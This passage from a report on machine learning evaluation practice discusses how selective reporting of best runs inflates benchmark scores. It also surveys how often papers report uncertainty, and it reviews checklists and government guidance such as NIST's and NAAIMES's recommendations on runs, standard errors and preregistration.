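A mismatch is harder to notice when each number is legitimate on its own. Suppose two methods have the same normal distribution of scores, and a team compares the best of its own five runs with its rival's true average. The team comes out ahead unless all five runs fall below the average, which happens only 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Its average lead is 1.16 standard deviations. xAI's chart for Grok 3 had the same kind of mismatch, because it compared majority votes over 64 attempts with single attempts.

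Teams can also make a rival look worse than it is by rerunning it with poor settings. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers on networks that learn from linked data, such as citations between articles. In 67.1 per cent of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

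That figure probably overstates how often researchers neglect rival methods. The best published score for a method is the highest of many, so an honest rerun will often score lower. Ritzert also made no correction for testing many results, and treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. The share of individual results that were too low was smaller, at 29.6 per cent on the worst dataset.

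### How often papers report uncertainty

Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, a large machine learning conference, for statistical terms. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts read 445 papers published up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers programs that predict which parts of software contain bugs.

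| Survey | Papers | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and colleagues | 194 at ICLR 2017 | 11 mention confidence intervals, 11 mention hypothesis tests |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 on language model benchmarks | 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* | 101 on defect prediction | 46 use statistical tests; of 83 with repeated results, 32 give a measure of spread |
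| Ritzert | Graph-learning papers by year | Standard deviations in 36% of papers in 2017 and about 80% in 2022, with no further rise |

These counts aren't directly comparable. A search for terms misses papers that print standard deviations without naming a test, while Bean and colleagues had experts judge whether a paper used any uncertainty estimate in comparing results. Still, the table suggests that habits differ widely between fields. The computing needed for repeated runs can't explain all of the difference, because a confidence interval over test questions takes no extra runs, yet only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used any kind of uncertainty estimate or test.

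Yuan and Zobel write that testing with several seeds has become a convention, but many recent papers give only the average. Readers of those papers can't tell how a one-point lead compares with the noise.

### What checklists and official guidance require

NeurIPS asks authors whether they report error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under its guidelines, which *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces, authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also explain the calculation and its assumptions. The question does not cover the number of runs or how authors chose which ones to report.

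Authors can also answer no when a checklist asks about error bars. *SHARP* (2025), a paper on making training problems for reasoning models, states in its checklist that its main tables have no error bars, confidence intervals or tests. The checklist makes the omission visible to reviewers but doesn't prevent it. Sometimes the omission is reasonable. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives no error bars because its experiment only re-scored existing outputs by fixed rules, which involves no randomness.

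ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language processing conferences, has a checklist that addresses selection more directly. Authors should make clear whether a result comes from a single run, the maximum over several seeds or an average. A journal checklist reproduced in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) is stricter. Authors have to state whether they report the number of runs behind each result and whether they have avoided "silently ignoring unsuccessful or unsatisfactory experiments". Reviewers can check whether the paper reports the number of runs, but they have to trust authors' answers about ignored experiments.

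Government bodies have also begun to publish guidance, which is voluntary so far. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that covers how to analyse and report results, and invited comments until the end of March. A report that NIST described in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. A benchmark score has a different standard error for each.

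The most detailed official advice on selection is in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. They recommend that evaluators:

- report standard errors or intervals with their results;
- run several trials per question and document the number;
- state whether a score is pass@k, a majority vote or an average;
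- record the settings they tried and discarded;
- adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those behind the final score.

For the last of these, they suggest using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The split prevents selection on the test set but makes the score less precise. With 500 questions and a score near 50 per cent, keeping a quarter for the final test doubles the standard error, from 2.2 to 4.5 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

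The document also recommends preregistration as best practice, in which evaluators fix their plan before they test a model. An evaluator who has committed to a number of runs and a way of summarising them can't quietly replace a bad result with a better one. The document doesn't cover tests of agents, where runs are longest and most expensive.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes a stricter reporting standard for language models in software engineering. Authors would have to give a confidence interval for every main result and a measure of stability, such as the standard deviation. They would also have to report the date of each test, since a commercial model can change.

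There is little evidence that any of these rules changed what researchers do. Bethard found no decline in risky uses of seeds between 2015 and 2021. In graph learning, reporting of standard deviations rose from 36 per cent in 2017 until around 2022. The first NeurIPS reproducibility checklist, introduced in 2019, may have helped, but Ritzert's counts can't separate its effect from a general change of habits. The official guidance of 2026 is too recent to judge.

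### The argument from cost

The main argument against strict rules is that repeated training is too expensive for large models. Bajgar and colleagues add that researchers may prefer to spend the money on tuning, because reviewers seem to reward high scores more than sound statistics.

Researchers can still report single runs honestly. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment that used one training run per condition because computing resources were limited. The researchers state that this rules out formal statistical inference and that firm conclusions would need at least five seeds. Bethard recommends a similar acknowledgement when resources allow only one seed. If a team trains once and reports the result, its score is uncertain but not inflated by selection.

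Cost is a much weaker excuse for hiding k. A company that submits the best of 27 variants has already paid for all 27, and publishing the number would cost it nothing. The number reveals little about the unreleased variants, which the company may have commercial reasons to keep secret. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. If companies published k, readers could use Yang and Chen's curves to judge whether a lead is larger than selection alone would produce.
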